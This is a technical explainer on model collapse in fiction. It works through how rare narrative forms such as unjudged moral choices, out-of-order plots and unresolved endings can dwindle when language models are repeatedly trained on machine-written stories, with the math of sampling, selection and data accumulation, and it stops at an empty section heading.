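# Model collapse and the loss of rare stories when language models are trained on machine-written fiction

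## What it means to train a model on stories written by earlier models

In model collapse, generative models get worse over successive rounds of training on the output of earlier models. Researchers have mostly studied it with general measures, such as prediction error on encyclopedia text or the variety of generated faces. A more specific worry with fiction is that a model trained on machine-written stories might keep producing fluent, well-formed stories but lose the unusual ones, such as those with plots told out of order, choices that nobody in the text condemns or excuses, or endings that leave the problem unresolved.

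### How a language model learns and writes

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a model's predictions for the word after "So long and thanks for": 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". Training repeats such predictions across an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers each time so that the actual next word gets more probability. To write, the computer draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

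The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one given everything before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model implicitly defines a probability distribution over entire stories. The probability that its next story will end unresolved is the sum of the probabilities of all stories that end that way. We can therefore talk about the share of a kind of story, meaning the fraction of a story collection that belongs to that kind, and compare the share in human fiction with the share in a model's output.

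The text a model writes also depends on the sampling settings. One setting, the temperature T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" in the example above rises from 44% to about 58%, and "that" falls from 8% to about 2%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable words that together reach a chosen total probability. With a total of 90%, "that" is removed. A model's text can therefore be narrower than the distribution it learned, even before a second model is trained on that text.

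A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model. Given the opening of a story, it continues the story. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of answers where one is better, and reinforcement learning from scores on the model's own answers. Base models learn from far more text than post-training adds. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality or longer text, then post-trained them on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers.

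### Why developers generate stories

Developers train on machine-written stories partly because they need more text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) attributes the turn to synthetic data to a shrinking pool of usable human text. Demand has also grown, with Meta training its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. The shortage may be less severe than this suggests, since *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about a quadrillion available tokens. But most of that isn't fiction, let alone the kind a developer wants, and a model can write stories to order at little cost.

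Control over content is probably the better reason for training on machine-written stories. TinyStories is a collection of short stories, 470 million tokens in total, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level. A collection this uniform would be hard to assemble from published books. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) chose TinyStories for their experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* because even very small models can learn to write coherent English from it.

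Developers also want examples of how an AI character should behave. Web text includes a good deal of science fiction about murderous computers, and Tice and colleagues suspected that a model might learn from it what to expect of AIs. They had six models write some 15 million documents, including science fiction passages and film plot summaries, in which an AI faces a difficult choice, takes either the good or the bad option, and the text explains why it avoided the other. These documents are designed to have a right answer, so a story collection built the same way would contain few unjudged choices even before later models were trained on it.

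### One round, and a chain of rounds

A round is one cycle in which a model trains and writes text, and that text enters the next model's training data. Research papers usually call this a generation or an iteration. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) breaks the cycle into steps that carry over easily to fiction. Model 1 trains on a collection of human stories, then writes several thousand stories. These form a new collection, either alone or mixed with other stories. Model 2 trains on that collection and writes its own stories, and the cycle continues.

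Training a model once on another model's output is routine in AI development, where a smaller model often learns from a larger one. Xie and Hu distinguish the effects of one such round from model collapse, which builds up over several. Repeated rounds can happen without anyone planning them. For example, one company's model writes stories, some of them end up on the web or in a public dataset, and another company's model learns from them a year later.

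Laboratory chains of models differ in ways that affect how to interpret their results. Briesch and colleagues train a new model from scratch in every round, so only the text passes from one model to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, instead start from a model already trained on a large text corpus and train it further on the new data, so each of their models has that earlier training whatever the new data contains. The source of the text also varies. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sample from small base models, while the documents of Tice and colleagues come largely from finished assistants following instructions.

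The largest difference lies in what each new training set contains. Replacement is a regime in which each round's training data is only the newest model's output. Accumulation is a regime in which each round's synthetic data joins the original human data and all earlier synthetic data. Fresh human text is human writing that no earlier model in the chain trained on, and that developers add in a later round. Suppose a chain starts from 10,000 human stories and each later round brings in 10,000 more from somewhere. The training sets then look like this:

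| Regime | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10,000 human | 10,000 by model 1 | 10,000 by model 2 |
| Accumulation | 10,000 human | 10,000 human + 10,000 by model 1 | 10,000 human + 10,000 by model 1 + 10,000 by model 2 |
| Accumulation with fresh human text | 10,000 human | 10,000 human + 9,000 by model 1 + 1,000 fresh human | 10,000 human + 9,000 by model 1 + 9,000 by model 2 + 2,000 fresh human |

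The nine-to-one mix in the last line follows one of the settings Briesch and colleagues used. In round 3, human writing makes up none of the training set under replacement, a third under accumulation, and 40% with fresh human text. Under accumulation, the human fraction in round n is 1/n, so it approaches zero even though the training set still contains every original human story. With one fresh human story for every nine synthetic ones, the human fraction approaches 10%.

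Papers use different terms for these setups. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) lists a fully synthetic loop, a synthetic augmentation loop and a fresh data loop, which correspond roughly to the three lines of the table. In an in-between case, data pile up as under accumulation, but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the pile. This may be closer to practice when a developer has a fixed training budget.

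Fresh human text has to be both new and written by people. In one of their settings, Shumailov and colleagues bring back a random 10% of the original data in each round. That text is human but old, so it can't supply a kind of story that the original collection lacked. It is also getting harder to guarantee that new text is human. Briesch and colleagues point out that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also use language models to produce text.

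### The tail of fiction

The tail of a distribution is its rare part. In fiction, the tail consists of the kinds of story, ending or situation that make up a small share of what people write.

Take one plot. A woman clearing out her dead father's house finds a letter which proves that he cheated his brother out of the family farm. The brother's children are poor. In a conventional version she hesitates, tells her cousins, and feels the better for it. Three other versions are candidates for the tail:

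- **An unjudged choice.** She burns the letter. The narrator offers no verdict, and nothing in the later events rewards or punishes her. One reader can defend her and another despise her on the same evidence.
- **A non-chronological plot.** The story opens years later at the cousins' table, goes back to a childhood quarrel on the farm, and only then reaches the letter. The reader learns what she did before learning why.
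- **An ending that resolves nothing.** The last scene has her sitting in the car outside her cousins' house with the letter in her bag. Whether she goes in, and who ends up with the farm, stays open.

All three versions could use much the same vocabulary as the conventional one. They differ from it in narrative features, which are properties of how a story is told rather than its wording. Counting distinct words or phrases would mostly miss this difference, and the problem recurs because wording is much easier to measure than plot.

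Whether such a version really is rare depends on the collection. An unresolved ending is presumably less unusual in a literary magazine than in a book of bedtime stories. Combinations are rarer still. If each of the three features appeared in one story out of ten, independently of the others, all three would appear together in one out of a thousand, which comes to ten stories in the collection of 10,000 above. (Real writers probably combine them more often than chance would.)

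Researchers define model collapse in different ways, and some of their definitions also refer to the tail. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose information about the tails, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The 2025 position paper by Schaeffer and Kazdan's group reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. Some are based on average prediction error over human data, others on shrinking variety or the disappearance of rare data. Average error can hold steady while error on rare material climbs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "model collapse" to mean error that worsens notably over the rounds, so a model that avoids collapse in their sense could still write fewer and fewer unresolved endings.

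### Repetition, resemblance and loss over rounds

Three different effects often go under the heading of AI making everything the same.

Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar answers when asked for the same thing many times. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measures this by collecting 50 answers from a model to each prompt, converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the similarity between pairs. Cross-model similarity means that different models, perhaps from competing companies, give similar answers. Round-on-round loss means that something present in the original data becomes rarer with each round of training on synthetic text. ("Loss" here does not have its technical meaning of prediction error.) *Artificial Hivemind* calls the first two effects "mode collapse", a term easily confused with model collapse.

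Even without successive rounds of training on machine-written text, a model may repeat itself because post-training narrowed the range of its output or because the sampling temperature is low, and models may resemble each other because their developers trained them on overlapping human text. Jiang and colleagues mention both shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible explanations for similarity between models, but do not determine the cause.

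Suppose 10% of human stories end unresolved, and model 1, trained on them, writes such endings 4% of the time. If models 2 and 3, each trained on its predecessor's stories, also write them 4% of the time, the loss happened once and later training on model-written stories did not increase it. If the rate instead falls to 1.6% for model 2 and 0.6% for model 3, the loss compounds. The gap between human stories and model 1's stories is the same in both cases, so someone who compares only those two can easily mistake a single drop for a growing loss.

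Researchers disagree even about how to measure similarity. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so they will look alike to some extent whoever wrote them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity score needs a suitable baseline, and that the original Artificial Hivemind work collected no human answers for comparison. The same objection applies to fiction, since a thousand stories about a lighthouse keeper will resemble each other whether machines or people wrote them.

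The effects interact. A model that repeats itself produces a narrow training set for its successor. If models from different companies also resemble each other, drawing synthetic stories from five of them may add less variety than it seems to.

### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

When models are trained repeatedly on stories written by earlier models, do rare narrative features make up a smaller share of the fiction each round? If so, how much human writing, old or new, would prevent this?

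No experiment yet seems to have both retrained models on their own stories and measured something like moral ambiguity, so any answer has to combine partial evidence.

Mathematical theory can show what happens to a rare kind of story under stated assumptions about sampling, the size of the collection and the supply of human text, but its models are very simple and treat a "story" as little more than a label. Retraining experiments train real chains of language models, but the models are typically small, and the experiments tend to measure prediction error or variety of wording. In retelling experiments, a model rewrites a story, then rewrites its own version, and so on. These experiments can follow a plot through many steps, but they involve no training, so the model never changes.

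Comparisons of human and machine fiction let researchers examine the features at issue most directly, including moral framing, chronology and endings. But they capture only one moment, and they run into the problem of the 4% model above. Studies that compare a base model with the assistant built from it can show how much of the narrowing happens in post-training, without a chain of training rounds. The machine-written story collections that developers now train on indicate what enters the chain, and sometimes how much human writing is mixed in.

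## How rare kinds of story disappear when a model learns from its own samples

Shumailov and colleagues named model collapse in a 2023 preprint, and *Nature* published a version in 2024. Their argument starts from the fact that one model's knowledge reaches the next only through a finite set of samples. Anything missing from those samples is lost unless the next model gets it from another source.

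Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical error, which they consider the main one, comes from the limited size of the sample and vanishes as the sample grows towards infinity. If a model writes a non-chronological story once in a thousand and produces 500 stories, the set will more likely than not contain none. Expressivity error comes from a model too simple for its data. In their example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts a lot of probability in the gap, where there is little or no data. Approximation error comes from the learning procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

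To isolate statistical error, one can imagine a model that perfectly reproduces the share of each possible outcome in its training data. In each round, a new model is trained on a sample drawn from the last one. If the new sample replaces all earlier data, an outcome missing from it gets a share of zero and can never return. After enough rounds only one outcome remains, and each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original share. For example, if 10% of human stories end unresolved, there is a 10% chance that eventually every story will.

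Suppose each story gets one number, such as how far its telling departs from chronological order, and the model fits a bell curve to those numbers, learning only their average and spread. If each round trains on the same number of samples from the previous round's model, the spread provably shrinks to zero over repeated rounds, so every story ends up equally far from chronological order.

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, using OPT-125M, a very small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new version on the previous version's continuations of those articles. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on real text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. In the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

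These results show that loss happens eventually, but not how quickly. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out the speed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. For the bell curve with 100 samples per round, their bound implies that the spread has very probably fallen below a tenth of its original value by about round 2,100. With 5,000 samples per round, the figure is about 106,000. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the growing distance between the original bell curve and its later copies, which Shumailov and colleagues also proved, comes from the average drifting and not from the spread shrinking. A proof of "collapse" in this sense is therefore little evidence of what happens to the tail.

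### Loss by chance

Take a form of story with share $p$ and a model that has learned this share exactly. If the model writes $N$ stories, the probability that none of them has the form is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If a form appears once in a thousand stories, a set of 5,000 stories will contain five copies on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%.

Over several rounds the risk grows, because the number of copies fluctuates. If a round happens to produce only two copies, the next model learns a share of two in 5,000, and its own sample can easily miss the form. Mathematicians treat this as a branching process. Each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next round, with an average of one. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a single copy has no descendants left after $k$ rounds. Then

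$$q_0 = 0, \qquad q_k = e^{\,q_{k-1}-1}$$

which gives 0.37 after one round, 0.53 after two and 0.73 after five. Five copies all have to die out for the form to vanish, and $0.73^5$ is about 0.21. So the form has a 21% chance of disappearing within five rounds, although nothing in the process is biased against it.

The same formula, which Suresh and colleagues derive in an equivalent form, gives the chance of loss for other numbers of copies:

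| Expected copies at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.02% |

The risk of losing a form depends on how many copies it has, so it falls quickly as the collection grows. With five million stories instead of 5,000, the one-in-a-thousand form would have 5,000 copies per round, and the chance of losing it would take roughly 14,000 rounds to reach 50%. According to Suresh and colleagues, the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Their formula closely matched the number of surviving phrases in tests on simple language models that predict from short word sequences, with a million words sampled per round.

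In Shumailov and colleagues' own mathematical model, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of its variety. Given the amount of public text, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

That is reassuring about total collapse, but somewhat less so about stories. Their estimate counts tokens, and a collection holds far fewer stories than tokens because each story uses hundreds or thousands of them. Some forms are also rare enough to stay at risk in a large collection. Under the earlier assumptions, ten stories in 10,000 combine an unjudged choice, a non-chronological plot and an open ending, and the table shows an 18% chance that this combination vanishes within ten rounds. A form that appears once in a million stories has only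 five copies among five million. Still, these calculations treat a kind of story as a label that a model either has or lacks. A real model might write a non-chronological story about a farm because it has seen non-chronological stories about something else, so it could recover a combination that its last training set missed.

Across many chains, chance also leaves the average share of the one-in-a-thousand form unchanged. The form disappears from 21% of chains within five rounds, but the remaining 79% have on average a little over six copies of it instead of five. So chance alone would reduce some rare forms and spread others.

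### The squeeze from cautious sampling

The calculations so far assume that the model samples stories from exactly the distribution it learned. In practice, developers usually lower the temperature or cut off unlikely words with top-p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for the top-p threshold and notes that practitioners almost always combine temperature with a cutoff of this kind. Sampling unlikely words freely can make a story incoherent because many of them are mistakes, but cutting them off also removes good ones.

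Consider the woman who finds the letter about the farm. Suppose that in human versions of the plot she does one of five things:

- She tells her cousins (60%).
- She hides the letter and someone finds it (25%).
- She quietly sends her cousins money (10%).
- She burns it and regrets it (4%).
- She burns it, and nothing in the text judges her (1%).

If we apply a temperature of 0.7 to these shares, as a sampler would to words, the exponent $1/T$ is about 1.43. This reduces small shares proportionally much more than large ones, and the five shares become roughly 72, 21, 5.6, 1.5 and 0.2%. If a second model learns these new shares exactly and also samples at 0.7, the shares become 84, 14, 2.2, 0.3 and 0.02%. In two rounds, the unjudged burning of the letter has gone from one story in a hundred to one in five thousand.

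The ratio between a kind's share in a model's output and its share in the training data is its survival ratio:

$$\text{survival ratio} = \frac{\text{share in the model's output}}{\text{share in its training data}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the kind is shrinking. For the five choices, the ratios are:

| Share in human stories | Model 1's output | Survival ratio | Model 2's output | Survival ratio |
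|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 1.20 | 84% | 1.16 |
| 25% | 21% | 0.83 | 14% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.56 | 2.2% | 0.39 |
| 4% | 1.5% | 0.38 | 0.3% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.21 | 0.02% | 0.09 |

Rarer choices have lower ratios, and each ratio below 1 falls further in the second round. The loss therefore speeds up under a low temperature, whereas the earlier example of unresolved endings, where the share went from 10% to 4% to 1.6%, had a constant ratio of 0.4. It speeds up because $k$ rounds at temperature $T$ have the same effect as a single round at temperature $T^k$. Two rounds at 0.7 equal one at 0.49. Even at a milder 0.9, nine rounds equal one at about 0.39, which would leave the 1% choice with a share of about 0.002%.

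Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, prove more generally that a temperature below 1 always widens the gap between the most and least common outputs, while a temperature above 1 always narrows it. They conclude that at any temperature other than 1, a model trained repeatedly on its own samples degenerates unless each round includes enough outside data. The model ends up either producing only a handful of outputs or treating a large set of outputs as equally likely. For fiction, the second outcome would presumably mean nonsense.

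Top-p alone, by contrast, causes a single abrupt loss in this example and then stops. With a threshold of 0.9 on the original shares, the sampler keeps the first three choices, which together reach 95%, and removes both versions in which she burns the letter. The survival ratio of those two is zero after one round. The remaining shares rescale to about 63, 26 and 11%, and a second cut at 0.9 changes nothing because the first two choices total just under 90%. The losses continue if the sampler applies a temperature of 0.7 before the 0.9 cut. Only two choices then remain after the first round, and in the third round she tells her cousins in every story.

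In a set of 5,000 stories, the 1% choice starts with 50 copies, and chance alone would almost never remove it within ten rounds. At a temperature of 0.7, the expected number of copies falls to about ten in the first round and one in the second, when there is a 37% probability that the set contains none. A larger collection would delay the disappearance by only a few rounds, because the survival ratios don't depend on the number of stories. Cautious sampling is therefore a greater danger to fiction than chance, at least where collections are large and the forms in question aren't extremely rare.

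Survival ratios can also help tell the two causes apart. If chance were the only cause, the ratios of many rare kinds would scatter around 1. If most of them lie below 1 and the rarest kinds have the lowest ratios, chance alone is a poor explanation.

### From words to stories

The five-choice example is an illustration, because real samplers apply temperature and top-p to each word, not to plot choices. The effect on a kind of story depends on which words make it rare. If the daughter's decision comes down to one verb, the example is about right. If a non-chronological plot needs three unlikely turns, each with a probability of 20%, its share is 0.8%, and a temperature of 0.7 cuts that to about 0.18%, a survival ratio of 0.22.

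Lowering the sampling temperature can also make a rare kind of story more common. Suppose an ending stays open only if the story passes up ten opportunities to resolve the plot, each time with a probability of 80%. About 11% of stories then end unresolved. At a temperature of 0.7, each 80% becomes 88%, since staying open is the likelier option every time, and the share of unresolved endings rises to 27%. The sampling settings alone are therefore not enough to predict whether a narrative feature will become rarer or more common, and finding out requires counting the stories.

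Experiments with real language models have mostly counted words. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, retrained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on their own continuations of Wikipedia articles, with no human continuations after the start. They repeated this for nine rounds under six sampling methods and scored how little each text repeated its own word sequences. On this scale, the human text scored 89. The scores before and after the nine rounds include the following:

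| Sampling method | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probabilities | 95 → 100 | 91 → 92 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 92 → 87 | 87 → 47 |
| Only the 50 likeliest words | 85 → 70 | 83 → 57 |
| Temperature of 0.9 | 88 → 25 | 83 → 24 |
| Beam search | 17 → 11 | 7 → 3 |

The OPT-125M experiment used beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and outputs the most probable one, with no random draw. Drayson and colleagues leave it out of their later tests because the collapse it causes is unrealistic. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026. The OPT-125M result is therefore weak evidence about what happens under ordinary sampling.

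The result at a temperature of 0.9 is harder to dismiss, because that setting seems harmless in any single round, yet both models lost about 70% of their score. Unaltered sampling kept the wording varied, but GPT-2's score on a separate measure of resemblance to human text fell from 90 to 7, while SmolLM2's fell only from 91 to 84. When a weak model samples freely, the next model learns its mistakes as if they were part of the language. Cautious sampling therefore gives up variety to reduce mistakes, and this trade-off is presumably milder for a better model.

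Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, separate the two causes most directly. They trained a small neural network on two Agatha Christie novels and one by Anthony Trollope, about 600,000 words and punctuation marks in total, then repeatedly retrained it on the novels plus all its earlier output. At a temperature of 1, where only chance is at work, prediction error on other books rose by about 0.0001 per round. At 0.7, which sharpens the probabilities, it rose by about 0.009, some 90 times faster. When they also trained the network on its own samples drawn at a temperature of 3, which flattens the probabilities, the error stopped rising at both settings. That supports their diagnosis, although in the larger GPT-2 the same kind of remedy only slowed the damage. Prediction error doesn't show which kinds of plot were lost, and three novels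 are far too few to contain a meaningful range of rare plots.

Some of the fast losses in the literature may come from the way the stories were sampled. The chance calculation assumes that the model draws each story independently, but Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a common setup that breaks this assumption. A sampler gets its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting a single seed for a whole batch gives every text in the batch the same random draws. If the next round reuses the seed, the same draws favour the same words again, and fine-tuning has made those words more probable.

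Liu and Han retrained seven models of up to four billion parameters for three rounds on texts generated with shared random seeds, and the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique dropped from about 0.98 to between 0.05 and 0.38. When they changed only the seeds, giving each text its own, the fraction stayed at 0.98 or above in all seven. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They also found that a published model-collapse experiment had shared a seed across its batches, and its released data contain the kind of duplicates this would produce. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models they ran became incoherent within three rounds while their wording stayed varied, much as GPT-2 did in the experiment by Drayson and colleagues. Three rounds are also too few to reveal a gradual loss of variety.

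### Selection for quality

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They generate more than they need and keep what a person or a scoring model rates highly. Users do something similar when they post the one story out of several that they liked. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse the effect of this on repeated training. In their model, someone generates several candidates and picks one, with a probability that increases with its score $r$. When the number of candidates is large, the probability of a story $x$ changes from one round to the next as follows:

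$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r}}$$

Stories that score above average become more common, and the rest become rarer. If each model trains only on the selected stories, the highest-scoring ones eventually displace all others. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds of this amount to preference training with strength proportional to $t$, even though no developer ran preference training.

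Suppose 10% of a model's stories end unresolved, and a developer generates stories in pairs, keeps one from each, and trains the model on those. When only one of the two is resolved, the developer is twice as likely to keep it. The share of unresolved endings then falls from 10% to 7%, 4.8% and 3.3% over three rounds. With many candidates instead of two, the share roughly halves each round. This modest preference could arise without anyone disliking open endings, if a scorer treats completeness as a sign of good writing.

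Low temperature fits the same formula. Since $p^{1/T}$ equals $p \cdot e^{(1/T-1)\log p}$, sampling at a low temperature works like selecting stories by a score that rises with their probability. At a temperature of 0.7, the score is about 0.43 times the logarithm of the probability. Selection for quality shrinks the tail in the same way if more typical stories get higher scores. That seems likely when the scoring model was trained mostly on typical stories, but it is an assumption, and Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on simple synthetic data and small images, not on text.

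Selecting by score differs from sampling at a low temperature in two ways. A low temperature penalises rarity itself, so a form's survival ratio falls as the form gets rarer. A fixed score penalises particular features, however common they are, and once a low-scoring form is rare its survival ratio settles near a constant, about one half in the example with many candidates. A developer can also change the score. If the scorer favoured open endings two to one, the same arithmetic would raise their share from 10% to 18% in a single round with many candidates. No temperature below 1 could do this for a minority choice on the five-item menu.

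## Replacing human stories versus adding machine stories to them

Most of the calculations so far assume that each model trains only on the stories of the model before it. Few developers would treat their whole supply of fiction this way. Old novels remain available when a new model comes out, and *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) quotes an investor who expects *The Lord of the Rings* to stay in the training data whatever machines write. Under accumulation, developers keep the human stories and add synthetic ones. In the simple cases that researchers can solve exactly, a model's average error then levels off. Rare kinds of story can still become rarer, because they count for so little in the average.

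### Why the error levels off

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this for linear regression. Suppose we want to predict readers' rating of a story from $d$ measurements, such as its length and number of characters. The true rating is a weighted sum of the measurements plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Model 1 estimates the weights from $T$ stories that people have rated. It then generates new ratings for the same stories by adding fresh noise to its predictions, and the next model learns from those ratings. The machine ratings stand in for synthetic stories.

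The error of model $n$ is the average squared gap between its predictions and the true weighted sum. Under replacement, as Dohmatob's group had shown earlier, it is

$$E_{\text{replacement}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Under accumulation, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulation}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The fraction in front is the error of model 1, which was trained only on human data. Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.645, accumulation never raises the error more than about 65% above model 1's, however many rounds follow.

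Later models under accumulation also train on more data, which might be the real reason they do better. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a third regime, in which the developer throws away the old data but collects $n$ times as many ratings from the newest model in round $n$. The training sets are then as large as under accumulation. The error relative to model 1 works out as follows:

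| Round | Replacement | Replacement with growing sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

More data slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

When machine stories are added to the human ones, batch $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the training set on arrival, so its noise shifts the estimated weights by $1/i$ as much as it would alone. Later models inherit this shift at the same size. Because the error is squared and the noise in different rounds is independent, round $i$'s contribution to the error is scaled by $1/i^2$. Under replacement, each new batch is the entire training set, so every round contributes its full error.

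The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ has infinitely many terms but a finite total. The second and third terms are each at most 1/4, so they add up to at most 1/2. The next four are each at most 1/16 and add up to at most 1/4, and the eight after that add up to at most 1/8. The total therefore can't exceed $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$, which is 2. The exact value is $\pi^2/6$.

The proof assumes that the true rule has the same form as the model, that there are more stories than measurements, and that each round adds equally many ratings. The assumption that matters most for fiction is that the noise averages to zero. Suppose every machine batch shifts the estimates by the same amount $b$ in the same direction. By the same weighting, the total shift is $b$ times $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, which grows slowly but without limit. After 100 rounds it is about $4.2b$, compared with $99b$ under replacement.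 Accumulation therefore only slows the growth of systematic errors, though it keeps random errors bounded.

### Accumulation and loss by chance

Kazdan and colleagues carry the argument over to the bell curve, where replacement makes the spread shrink to zero. With $N$ samples per round under accumulation, the expected variance (the square of the spread) settles at a fixed fraction of its original value:

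$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{N})}{\pi/\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 samples per round, accumulation preserves 98.4% of the variance, and even with ten it preserves 84%. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) derives the same limit for several measurements at once.

A list of each kind of story's share can lose one rare kind while keeping the others, which a bell curve can't do because it has only a middle and a spread. With chance as the only threat, the form that appears in five of 5,000 human stories had a 21% chance of vanishing within five rounds under replacement. Under accumulation, it can't vanish from the collection, because the five human stories are still there. Its share still varies by chance, but the variation from round $i$ again counts for only $1/i$. However many rounds follow, the share typically ends up within about 0.04 percentage points of the original 0.1%.

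So accumulation practically removes the danger of losing a form by chance. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) also treats the model as only a list of shares, which its simulations follow over 200 rounds. The estimated shares can return to the true ones when a fixed or slowly declining part of each round's data is real. This result, too, concerns samples drawn without favouring common outcomes. A low temperature, or a scorer that rates tidy endings higher, pushes the shares in the same direction every time.

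### When the synthetic data are wrong in the same way

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study such lasting errors. They also use linear regression, but they define synthetic data as any data from a distribution that differs from the real one. The rule behind the synthetic ratings has somewhat different weights, and $c^2$ measures the mismatch. If a fraction $p_2$ of all $n$ training examples is synthetic, and $n$ is large compared with the number of measurements $d$, the error is approximately

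$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2\,c^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error, which shrinks as the data grow. The second doesn't depend on the amount of data. If the noise variance and the mismatch are both 1, a tenth of the data is synthetic, and there are 100 examples per measurement, each term is 0.01. Even unlimited data with the same mixture could then only halve the error. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, because more data no longer brings the improvement developers expect.

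Their abstract gives 1% as an example of a harmful synthetic fraction, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1% for the same result. Neither number is a threshold, because the formula gives a lower limit on the error for any fixed fraction. That limit is tiny when the fraction is small. At 1%, with the mismatch still at 1, it is 0.0001, which starts to matter only at around 10,000 examples per measurement.

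Both results can be true because each lets a different quantity grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the size of each batch fixed and increase the number of rounds. Their mismatch comes from the limited number of ratings each model learns from, so larger batches would shrink it. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch and the synthetic fraction fixed and increase the total amount of data.

They also differ in what they count as a good outcome. In the accumulation formula, model 100 has a training set 100 times as large as model 1's, but its error is 63% larger. With 100 batches of human ratings, the error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of model 1's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues see the 63% increase as good news because the error is bounded, but the synthetic ratings were useless compared with additional human ratings.

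For fiction, the assumption of a fixed mismatch seems more accurate when developers sample cautiously or select stories by score. A model that writes too few open endings because of its temperature setting will still write too few of them if it generates a million stories.

In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, the best weight for synthetic data approaches zero as the amount of data grows, which amounts to throwing it away. They also consider mixing real data into every round of training. This restores the normal benefit of more data, but in simulations where half of each round's data was real, it did worse than training on the real half alone. It also requires knowing which data are real.

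They also tested the idea on BabiStories, a collection of 2.2 million stories in simple language written by the open model Mixtral. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on these stories, had it write new ones at a temperature of 1 without a top-p cutoff, and trained further models on mixtures of the original and new stories. Even moderate amounts of the new stories slowed the improvement that came with more training text. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not go far enough to show it. Because the "real" stories were also machine-written, the experiment can't show whether human narrative forms get lost.

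### Training on a sample of the pile

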